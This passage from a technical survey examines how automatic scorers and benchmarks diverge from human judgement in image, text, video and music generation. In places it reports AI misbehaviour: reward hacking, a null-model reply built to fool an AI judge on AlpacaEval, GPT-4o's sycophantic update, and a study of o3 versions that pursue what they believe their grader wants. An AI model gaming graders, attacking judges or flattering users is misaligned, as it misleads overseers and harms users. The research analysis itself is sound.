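| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points below it for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift. GenEval's detector and CLIP have stayed the same, while the images have become less like those on which they worked well. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table is likely to fail because their bounding boxes overlap.

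The error also changes the ranking, since people rank Gemini first but it comes third on GenEval. From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini, the share of images judged correct rose by 51 points in human ratings and by 31 on GenEval. GenEval therefore understates progress for models not trained on it.

GenEval's errors can instead favor a model trained on it. The Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.95, almost 20 points above Gemini. But people judged 93% of Gemini's images correct, so even a perfect model could be only 7 points more accurate. Most of the lead must come from images that are easier for the detector and CLIP to recognize.

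Suppose 75 of a base model's 100 images are correct, but GenEval passes only 63 of them and none of the incorrect ones. Training that only makes objects larger, better separated and easier to detect could raise the score from 0.63 to 0.75 without producing any more correct images. When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on a different object detector, they saw a similar change, towards simple scenes centred on the objects.

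This mechanism probably does not account for the whole gain from 0.63 to 0.95. On prompts from DrawBench, which do not follow GenEval's templates, the same model's ImageReward score rose from 0.85 to 1.06 and its CLIPScore from 0.285 to 0.293. This suggests that it did learn to follow prompts better. The audit did not include a Flow-GRPO model. Having people check the model's images for the 553 prompts would show how much of the 0.95 reflects images that people also judge correct.

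### A new benchmark becomes a reward

Kamath and colleagues proposed GenEval 2 as a replacement. It has 800 prompts, each with three to ten requirements, such as an object, a material, a number or a relation. People judged that the best of the eight models, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, met every requirement in only 35.8% of its images.

The automatic metric, Soft-TIFA, has a vision-language model answer one question per requirement. It combines the probabilities the model assigns to the right answers using a geometric mean, so one clear failure lowers the score sharply. Soft-TIFA gave a correct image a higher score than an incorrect one in 94.5% of possible pairings, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore.

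However, Soft-TIFA's scores are not percentages of correct images. An image with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, although a person would mark it wrong. This is partly why Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 44.6 out of 100 on the original prompts, while people gave it 31.0. GenEval's scores for recent models are too low, while its successor's are too high.

Six months later, *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 20,000 prompts generated from GenEval 2's official template and tested them on the benchmark's 800 prompts. With several rewards combined, its best version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 12.4 to 51.6. Training to raise this metric had again put a model with 2.5 billion parameters above Gemini, one of the strongest image generators, which scored 44.6. The two papers seem to use the same scale, since FLUX.1-dev scores 23.3 in one and 21.1 in the other.

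The starting score of 12.4 may also be low because the base model was run without guidance. On ordinary prompts, Ping and colleagues report a PickScore of 19.99 for the base model, much closer to the 20.51 that Zheng and colleagues measured without guidance than to the 22.34 they measured with it. The two teams used different prompts, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

Benchmark drift also occurs when a general vision-language model replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three such models, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each, VQAScore agreed less well with people on images from generators released after that model. Soft-TIFA was less affected, perhaps because its questions about single objects are easier to answer for unfamiliar kinds of image.

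### Reporting the training scorer

Results on the training scorer are the most exposed to over-optimization.

*Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) compares how accurately models render text in images. One model was a version of Qwen-Image-2512 trained with a reward from a text recognizer, a program that reads the words back. Ten people saw anonymized results from four models in random order and chose the one with the most accurate text. They chose the trained version 9.4% of the time and its base model 21.3% of the time, so the trained version got 31% of the choices between those two. A recognizer may accept letters that a person finds malformed. The developers of a competing method ran the study and trained this version themselves, so a better-tuned version might have done better.

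To detect this choice, a reader has to compare the training rewards with the reported metrics and look for different versions of the same scorer. If HPSv2.1 is counted as a training reward, five of the eight metrics in Zhao and colleagues' table were training rewards, so an average over all eight mostly reflects those five.

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on a text recognizer and tests on three other measures, GenEval, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, none of which is built mainly to read text. Its human comparison is weaker because one of the paper's authors was the only rater. That author judged images from the first 30 test prompts, a fixed rule that at least prevents choosing prompts after seeing the images.

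### Held-out scorers that share the same errors

The PickScore-trained Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium shows why shared errors matter. The table compares it with the guided base.

| | Base, with guidance | Trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore (training scorer) | 22.34 | 23.50 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.316 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.36 | 5.90 |
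| UnifiedReward | 3.03 | 3.37 |
| CLIPScore | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Four held-out scores rose along with PickScore, but this is limited confirmation because the scorers are not all independent. PickScore and HPSv2.1 share a CLIP backbone and were trained on images from the same period. Mannering and colleagues found that both also give attractive faces higher scores, so a model that only made people prettier could raise both.

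Counting scorers therefore overstates the evidence. By the formula for repeated votes on the same pair, five scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.7 independent scorers.

The two metrics that fell, CLIPScore and GenEval, measure how well an image matches its prompt. Their decline suggests that the model became worse at showing what the prompt asked for, though some of GenEval's drop may come from a detector that is less accurate on stylized images.

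*Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) measures how often a gain on one scorer carries over to others. It selects starting noise with a high predicted score on one scorer, then checks whether the resulting image beats an ordinary one on HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward and PickScore, separately and in every combination. Gains from selecting by HPSv2 or PickScore, the two targets the paper recommends, carried over more often than gains from selecting by ImageReward.

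Gains on HPSv2 and PickScore may carry over better to the other scorers because these two capture quality better, or because they share more errors with the others. ImageReward has a different backbone and gave its annotators different instructions, so an image that raises its score may not raise the others. Agreement among scorers cannot show whether the cause is better measurement of quality or shared errors. Choosing the starting noise is also a milder test than fine-tuning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

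A developer can check a held-out scorer by changing only the saturation of the base model's images, as *Guidance Matters* did with photographs. If the score rises, a similar rise after training may come only from stronger colours.

### Test prompts that resemble the training prompts

Templates make training prompts easy to generate, but also make them resemble the test prompts. GenEval's single-object task uses all 80 object classes. Its counting task allows 240 combinations of an object and a number from two to four, and the test contains 80 of them. Even if developers remove exact duplicates, a model trained on prompts for two clocks and four clocks is well prepared for a test prompt that asks for three.

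Ping and colleagues measured PickScore on GenEval 2's test prompts, which come from the same template as the training prompts, and on prompts from PickScore's own dataset, which they used only for evaluation. Comparing the two results gives a rough estimate of how the choice of benchmark changes the reported improvement.

| Model | Gain on template prompts | Gain on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | +4.72 | +2.52 |
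| FLUX.2 klein, 9 billion parameters | +5.23 | +2.92 |

With the same scorer, the same fine-tuned models gain almost twice as much on the familiar kind of prompt. This may be partly because the template prompts are short and leave more room for embellishment.

The reported improvement also depends on the amount of training. When Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on GenEval 2 alone, its scores on the other prompts rose at first and later declined. Tests on template prompts alone would not have shown the decline.

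### Weak and missing baselines

Developers can make their method look stronger by comparing it with weak baselines, even without meaning to. Zheng and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model outperforms the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. Neither larger model was trained on GenEval or the other rewards for this comparison, so the result shows that training on a scorer raises the score more than extra size does, but not that the smaller model makes better images.

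The settings of competing methods can also put them at a disadvantage. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* fairly gives every method the same number of generated images per iteration, but takes the competing methods' training settings from DanceGRPO. One of those methods, DDPO, failed on GenEval and on text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, perhaps because it needed different settings.

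In a composite score, including models that nobody would choose can change which model ranks first. Zhao and colleagues convert each of their eight metrics into standard deviations from the average of the 11 models in their table, then average the results. Their own model ranks first with a score of 1.116, ahead of the DiffusionNFT model trained in stages, which scores 1.015. Repeating the calculation without the unguided base model halves the lead to 0.05. Also leaving out the model trained on a weighted sum of rewards puts the DiffusionNFT model ahead by 0.09.

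The two removed models have very low PickScores and CLIPScores. Including them widens the spread on those metrics, so the DiffusionNFT model's advantage there counts for less. Zhao and colleagues also show the metrics separately, which lets a reader notice this.

Human studies have the same weakness when they leave out the base model. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people compared images from three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without knowing which was which. The new method received 51.4% of the choices and the others 29.4% and 19.2%. The paper presents this as a sign that its reward gains are not just over-optimization. But the base model was not among the options, so, as in the comparison of RA-GRPO with DanceGRPO, people might have liked it best. Zhao and colleagues' raters did not see the base model or a Flow-GRPO version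 either.

### One image per prompt, one training run

According to Kamath and colleagues, papers often report gains of two to three points on GenEval. With one image for each of the 553 prompts and a score near 75%, the standard error is about 1.8 points for a single model and up to 2.6 points for the difference between two models. A typical gain may therefore be due entirely to random variation in the starting noise.

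Published scores for the same model vary by similar amounts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 50% in the original GenEval paper and 44.8% in the later audit. FLUX.1-dev scored 66% in Zheng and colleagues' table and 62.9% in the audit. Differences in sampling settings may contribute to these gaps. A reader who takes the base model's score from one paper and the fine-tuned model's score from another therefore cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a real improvement.

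Choosing among seeds makes the problem worse. A developer who tries five and reports the best one gains about 2.1 points on average without changing the model. Testing both models on the same several seeds and reporting the average would prevent this.

Training also varies from run to run. Zhao and colleagues report a PickScore of 22.83 for their model in the main results and 22.62 in a table of component tests, although both figures are for the full method with the same smoothing setting. The difference of 0.21 is larger than the 0.17 by which the GenEval-trained Flow-GRPO model beat the guided base. A separate training run, an earlier version of the weights or a slightly different schedule could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, more than one training run is needed to confirm a gain of 0.17.

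### Average score or win rate

The same scores can give a high win rate or a tiny average gain, depending on which is reported. Suppose a fine-tuned model's PickScore is 0.02 points higher than the base model's on 90% of prompts and 0.02 lower on the rest. Its win rate according to the scorer is 90%, because every difference counts as a full win, no matter how small. Its average gain is only 0.016 points. With a gain of that size, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose the fine-tuned model's images 50.4% of the time.

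This matters most when the images being compared have similar scores. GRPO's normalization similarly magnifies tiny score gaps during training, an effect that *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls an illusory advantage.

*CAST* (2026) compared the scores of 307,772 images from four recent models, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. On a rescaled PickScore, the models' average scores ranged from 0.887 to 0.907. On GenEval 2 they ranged from 0.734 to 0.829, and the scores of individual images varied much more. *CAST* concludes that preference scorers no longer separate strong models well enough to train them.

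That conclusion rests on the standard deviation divided by the average, which is a weak measure for PickScore because its predictions depend only on differences between scores. The sample is also so large, at hundreds of thousands of images, that even a difference too small for anyone to see will be statistically significant.

The average score gap can also mislead, so it is better to convert each prompt's gap into a predicted probability that the fine-tuned output is preferred, then average those probabilities. If the average is close to 50% while the scorer's win rate is 90%, the win rate overstates the gain.

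### The case for fixed benchmarks

Fixed automatic benchmarks are practical to use throughout training. The audit took more than 23,000 human annotations to check 14 sets of images once, whereas a detector can score a new set every few hundred training steps. GenEval also shows why an image failed, such as a missing object or a wrong colour, which an overall preference vote does not.

Automated benchmarks also make results from different groups comparable. Zhao and colleagues used Zheng and colleagues' evaluation code, and the two papers give identical figures for the base models and the Flow-GRPO versions. Two human studies with different raters, prompts and questions would rarely agree so closely. Benchmark drift does less harm when neither model was trained on the benchmark and both make similar images, because the detector's errors then affect both.

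Some gains also extend beyond the training prompts. In a test on objects that did not appear in training, dFlowGRPO, a method related to Flow-GRPO, raised the score from 0.56 to 0.77. Memorized prompts cannot explain that rise, but it could still come from plain backgrounds and well-separated objects, which make any object easier for the detector to find. If people checked 200 images from each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points, small enough to confirm a real gain of 21.

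## Does the same gap appear in text, video and music?

The gap between scores and human judgement also appears in text and music, but few published results allow a comparison for video. The most direct evidence comes from text. Researchers have trained copies of one language model on different reward models (the usual name for preference scorers for text) and let the public vote on the results.

### Nine reward models and a public vote

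Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a set of tests meant to predict how well a reward model will work in training. To see which tests predict this well, they took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, an older benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores a good answer above a bad one. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with another drawn at random. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs.

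The nine copies then ran for six days in September 2024 on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), alongside the original and two other Llama models. Users cast 12,190 blind votes. The last column shows each score as a win rate over the original.

| Reward model used | Arena score | Implied human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 55% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 54% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 54% |
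| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 53% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 52% |
| None (original model) | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 49% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 49% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 49% |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. People clearly preferred four of the nine copies to the original, may have preferred one, and showed no sign of preferring the other four. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better results. The one with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest score, and InternLM2's smaller reward model produced a score 31 points higher than its larger one did.

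Pairwise accuracy on earlier human choices from the same site predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. A reward model's ability to reproduce people's ranking of 20 language models barely predicted them. This is a reason for caution about image scorers too, because their developers often cite this kind of system-level correlation.

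With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics before singling out accuracy. The negative result for RewardBench calls for caution too, because all nine models already scored well on it. Among models chosen for high scores, the remaining differences may mostly reflect how closely each developer had tuned to the test.

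A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area, and that a good average would hide that weakness.

### Why an accurate reward model can still train badly

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 1,865 prompts they wrote or collected. They paired most prompts with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% on those. They then tested whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how well it works for selecting answers and for training.

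Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from one language model. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In training, the benchmark separated only the poor reward models from the rest, and reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 led to nearly the same result.

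Some high-scoring reward models barely helped in training. This happened when the reward model and the language model being trained started from different models. Results were also worse when the two had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Both experiments measured "quality" by scores on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and similar skills, not by human votes. The contrast still resembles the one for images, where PickScore worked well for choosing one image out of 100 but was less reliable as a training target.

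A possible reason comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives almost the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. The gradient is then close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

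(variance of the reward)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance 1,000-fold raises this lower limit on training time tenfold. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores of likely answers further apart can therefore improve true quality faster, at least early in training. The variance also depends on which answers the language model tends to give, so a reward model that suits one language model can fail with another. The proof assumes exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it.

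Reward hacking is a different failure from slow learning, and Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *R-Align*. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model in separate runs with two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The language model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its average score collapsed with RRM-32B.

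Lai and colleagues looked at the reasons the judges wrote before each verdict. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge correctly picks a sympathetic answer over a cold one, but the reason it gives is that the answer uses bullet points. A language model trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points rather than to be sympathetic. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the real difference between the answers, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

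Lai and colleagues tested this explanation by training judges to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. On the same benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way gave unsound reasons for 29% of its correct verdicts, compared with 47% for one trained on verdicts alone. Language models trained with the new judges also did consistently better on science, coding, instruction following and general tasks. However, the soundness ratings came from Gemini 3 Pro, and the reason a judge writes may not be what determined its verdict.

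Developers also encounter this problem. In NVIDIA's report *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reward models with low RewardBench scores gave poor results, but the highest-scoring one did not always train the best model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the discrepancy between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model it trains.

### Length and formatting

People and judge models both tend to prefer longer answers with headings and lists. This preference is partly justified, because a longer answer may contain more useful information, but length is a poor guide to correctness. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline that prefers longer answers, NaiveVerbosityModel, on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. It picked the correct answer 46% of the time on average and only 31% of the time for coding, while guessing would get 50%.

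The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a judge model to compare a language model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) found that one model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on whether it was asked to be more concise or more verbose.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form,

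log-odds of a win = difference between the models + effect of length + effect of the instruction

The corrected win rate is what the fitted formula predicts when the two answers are equally long. Suppose the first term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the last term is zero. The log-odds are then 0.8, which gives a raw win rate of 69%. Removing the length term leaves 0.2, which gives a corrected win rate of 55%. In the actual benchmark, the correction narrowed the effect of the same requests for brevity or verbosity to a range of 41.9% to 51.6%, and raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

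The length correction can remove too much, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. It also doesn't adjust for other features of style. Arena's "style control" applies the same idea to human votes and adds headings, bold text and lists to the regression. When Frick and colleagues recalculated their results with style control, the reward models' accuracy on human choices predicted the scores slightly less well, while their accuracy on correctness predicted them as well as before. Some of the agreement between the reward models and voters was therefore probably about style. The *Nemotron-Cascade* results also suggest this, since language models trained with smaller reward models lost more of their benchmark score under style control than those trained with larger ones.

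### One reply to every question

Correcting for length does not protect a benchmark against someone who attacks its judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives every instruction the same reply, which answers none of them. The reply imitates the layout of the judge's own prompt so that the judge misreads where the two answers begin and end. They then used an automatic search to add a string of characters that made the attack more effective.

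The null model had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers tuned its reply without access to the benchmark's instructions.

No person would choose this reply, so it is an extreme case of a high score that doesn't reflect human preference. Zheng and colleagues searched for it deliberately, so the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning would find the same trick, and a developer who read the outputs would notice it at once. But it does show that people using an automatic win rate need to read the winning outputs.

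### When developers optimize for a voting board

Human votes avoid such tricks, but developers can choose which version of a model to submit. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an LMArena score of 1417, then second place. The score came from an experimental chat version, not the one people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

LMArena replied that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customized the entry for human preference. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. People had preferred the experimental version's answers, but it was a mistake to treat that preference as evidence about a different model.

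*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, criticized LMArena for letting some developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the results they wanted. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received scores 17 points apart.

Such noise can produce a gain through selection alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of eight points, the highest score will be about 16 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, selection also favours those that voters like better, and this part of the gain is real.

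LMArena replied that any developer could test several versions, that it published scores only for models released to the public, and that new votes after release would correct a score inflated by luck. This reply deals well with noise, provided the released model is the one tested, but it does less to address the paper's other complaint, that developers had unequal access to the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. In their own experiment, adding the site's data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark scored by a judge model, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Developers with more of the data could therefore fit their models to the site's prompts and voters.

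### Flattery that users liked at first

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. Users had found that the updated model praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared reply, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Before release, the automatic evaluations looked good and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it released the update because of the favourable evaluations and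 trial.

Here the reward came from people, and users in the trial agreed with it, but what people liked in a single reply conflicted with what they thought of the model after using it or seeing its replies to others. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both human raters and reward models sometimes chose a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a truthful one. A study that collects one quick vote per reply would count such flattery as a gain in preference.

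### Training towards the grader's wishes

Besides teaching a language model to flatter users, training can teach it to please whatever grades it. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what they believed the grader wanted.

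The later versions used what they had learned about the grader to decide what to do, which goes beyond picking up habits that score well, such as giving long answers. If this carries over to ordinary use, a model like this could do well on any evaluation whose grader it can recognize. However, the beliefs were artificial and all the versions came from one run, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in released products.

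### Video: better frames, less motion?

A reward can improve the look of a video's frames at the expense of its motion, or the reverse. Wu and colleagues, who developed RA-GRPO, fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.1 on VideoAlign's score for visual quality. They compared the fine-tuned model with the base model and with DanceGRPO on all three VideoAlign scores.

| | Wan2.1 | DanceGRPO | RA-GRPO |
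|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality (training scorer) | 2.478 | 2.721 | 2.978 |
| Motion quality | 0.177 | 0.239 | 0.303 |
| Text alignment | 0.153 | 0.235 | 0.297 |

With RA-GRPO, the visual quality score rose by 0.50 points, but the motion quality score rose by only 0.13. The two held-out scores are weak confirmation because the same network produces all three scores. The paper's human study covered only images.

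In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained and tested the same generator on the first frame of each video, with HPSv2 as the reward. The unscaled PickScore rose from 0.210 to 0.219, which predicts that people would prefer the new frame about 71% of the time. This score does not measure motion, since a video that opened with the same frame and then stood still would get the same score.

Xue and colleagues found that fine-tuning the video generator HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO raised its motion-quality score. They also had artists compare videos from before and after fine-tuning on 200 of the team's own prompts, and the artists generally preferred the later ones. The human and automatic results therefore agree in direction, but an overall preference doesn't show whether the artists were responding to smoother movement or better-looking frames.

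*DenseDPO* (2025) reports that annotators who compare two separately generated videos tend to choose the one with less movement, because movement brings more visible faults. Training on these choices can teach a generator to avoid faults by reducing movement. A scorer trained on them would also favour videos with less movement, and new raters might well agree with its scores.

To counter this, *DenseDPO* makes both videos in a pair by adding noise to the same real clip and having the generator restore it, so the two have similar movement and differ mainly in detail. Annotators also judge short segments instead of the whole video. With a third of the labelled data, the method gave much better motion than ordinary DPO and about the same visual quality. A human study of video therefore needs a separate question about the amount and quality of movement, as well as an overall vote.

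### Music: 85% according to the scorer, 60% according to listeners

The clearest comparison for music comes from *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned a text-to-music diffusion model on 20 rewards. The abstract reports an average win rate of 81.45% on the target rewards and a win rate of 60.95% in human judgements.

These two figures are not directly comparable because the first averages 20 rewards, some of which score a whole set of clips at once, and the second belongs to a single model. The two fine-tuned models that listeners judged allow a fairer comparison. One was trained on an aesthetics predictor that Bai and colleagues had built from human ratings. The other was trained on a per-song version of Fréchet audio distance (FAD), the audio counterpart of FID. This version compares short chunks of one piece with a collection of real music.

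| Reward used in training | Win rate on that reward | Win rate according to the aesthetics predictor | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics predictor | 85.2% | 85.2% | 60.2% |
| Per-song FAD | 93.9% | 78.3% | 61.0% |

Each of 21 listeners compared 20 pairs per model, giving 420 comparisons for each model. Both models clearly beat the base model, but by far less than their rewards indicated. The first model received only three fewer votes than the second, which is no evidence for Bai and colleagues' suggestion that it did worse because it had overfitted to the predictor.

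Much of the gap between 85% and 60% may come from how a win rate counts small differences. The predictor's average score rose from 0.19 to 0.64, on a scale where one unit is the standard deviation of the human ratings it learned from. If listeners' ratings of clips vary normally with that standard deviation, a clip from the fine-tuned model should get the higher rating with probability

Φ(0.45 / √2) ≈ 63%

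where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to the 60.2% that listeners gave. The average gain was therefore about right, even though the scorer's win rate was far too high. The calculation is rough, because the ratings also varied between prompts and raters. A side-by-side comparison removes that variation, so an accurate predictor would imply a somewhat higher human win rate than 63%.

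The predictor had little room left to distinguish good clips from better ones, because its scores for the fine-tuned model's clips clustered around 0.9 and it had rarely scored the music it learned from above 1. Bai and colleagues evened out the volume of each clip before scoring it, in case the generator learned to raise its reward through loudness. Improving one FAD reward could also worsen another. A model trained to bring its whole output closer to one music collection, as measured with one audio encoder, won 70.5% of comparisons on that measure but 1.0% when the distance to the same collection was measured with a different encoder.

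### The same score gap with very different votes

Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FlowDPO*, formed preference pairs for music using three automatic rewards, which measured production quality, match with the text, and musical consistency. Annotators then compared the fine-tuned model with its base model and three others on 100 prompts, with five annotators per pair. The table converts the published difference between wins and losses into win rates that count a tie as half a win.

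| Opponent | Lead in production-quality score | Human win rate, audio quality | Human win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Flow-400M) | 1.02 | 56% | 63% |
| MusicGen | 0.93 | 59% | 51% |
| MelodyFlow-1B | 0.97 | 78% | 68% |
| AudioLDM2 | 1.00 | 86% | 71% |

The fine-tuned model led every opponent by about one point on the production-quality score, yet its human win rate for audio quality ranged from 56% to 86%, depending on the opponent. A one-point lead evidently doesn't correspond to any fixed win rate among listeners. The scores cover many more prompts than the human study, which may explain some of the spread but hardly all of it.

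Listeners preferred the fine-tuned model to the base model overall and judged that it followed the text better, but two other metrics got worse. FAD worsened from 2.70 to 6.47, and CLAP, which measures how well the music matches the text, fell from 0.29 to 0.28. FAD measures distance from a set of existing recordings, so music that sounds cleaner than those recordings can score worse, as vivid images can on FID.

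Scorers for music are also catching up with those for images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained one on about 17,500 human comparisons, and it was 70.9% accurate on new pairs. It was right about 97% of the time when its scores for two clips were far apart, but only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, when they were nearly equal. A generator trained on small score differences between its own clips would therefore learn mostly from noise.

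Kim and colleagues used the scorer to adjust the starting noise of two music generators. The reward rose for both. The match with the text and the similarity to real music also improved for TangoFlux, which started with low scores, but got worse for a small version of Stable Audio Open, which started higher. This fits the idea from image models that a crude scorer helps most when the generator still makes obvious mistakes. No listeners rated these results, so people might still have liked both.

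### Where the media differ

In every medium, some easily produced feature raises scores but pleases people only up to a point. In text it is length and formatting, in images it is strong colour, and in video it is probably the lack of faults that comes with little movement. In music it may be polished production, though the studies above do not establish that scorers overvalue it.

Text is easier to check than other media because many answers are either right or wrong. Frick and colleagues could test reward models on mathematics and code without collecting human judgements. A program can also check some properties of an image, such as the number of objects. In music, it can check little beyond tempo and instruments, so evaluation depends more on listeners.

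Listening also takes time. Playing both clips in 300 pairs takes more than five hours if each lasts 32 seconds, the length that the generator in *DRAGON* produces. Bai and colleagues cut the clips to five seconds, which reduces this to 50 minutes, but listeners then can't hear whether a piece develops or loses coherence. Short video clips have the same drawback.

Language models also adapt their answers to the person judging them. A chatbot can praise its user, and researchers can tell it what its grader wants. Image, video and music generators usually receive only a description of what to make, so they have no close counterpart to GPT-4o's flattery. Their errors are more likely to be in the work itself, where a rater with enough time and the right question may find them.

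## What brings measured gains closer to human judgement?

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap between scores and human judgement by limiting training, using the scores differently, building better scorers and collecting new human labels. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other scorers. Most studies in which people compared images left out the base model, so they show that a remedy does less damage than ordinary fine-tuning, but not that people prefer its images to the base model's.

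### Penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty limits how far the model can move from the base model, but its effect on the gap between measured gains and human judgement depends on the scorer's errors. If the errors are independent and normal, a stronger penalty shrinks both the real gain and the error. If the errors are larger for images less like the base model's, as in the saturation example, a stronger penalty also increases the share of the remaining measured gain that is real.

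Early stopping also limits how much the model changes, and Gao and colleagues found that it affected the gold score of their language models in much the same way as a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues, however, found that it could not replace the penalty in image models. Choosing when to stop is also hard because the training score keeps rising. In one run in *HPSv3++*, FLUX.1-dev trained for 500 steps with HPSv3 as the reward, and the best stopping point differed by metric. CLIPScore peaked after 100 steps. GenEval peaked at 0.893 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.825, below its starting value of 0.870. HPSv2 rose throughout, from 0.277 to 0.329.

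### A penalty only for suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that penalizing all images equally slows learning even on images whose scores are trustworthy. For each image, their method takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training scorer and subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training scorer but only 20% and 30% on the others has a difference of 0.65, which suggests that the training scorer overrates it. The method penalizes only the roughly 10% of images with the largest differences.

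GARDO also replaces the frozen base model in the penalty with a copy of the current model, at least every 100 steps. This keeps the penalty from halting progress, but it removes the limit on the total change. If the penalty covered all images and each stage reached its optimum, n stages would multiply the base model's probabilities by exp(n·r/β), just as a single stage with β/n would. In the saturation example, four stages at β = 1 would produce the same model as one stage at β = 0.25, with no gain in human value.

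To preserve variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. It measures this distance with DINOv3, a general image-recognition network.

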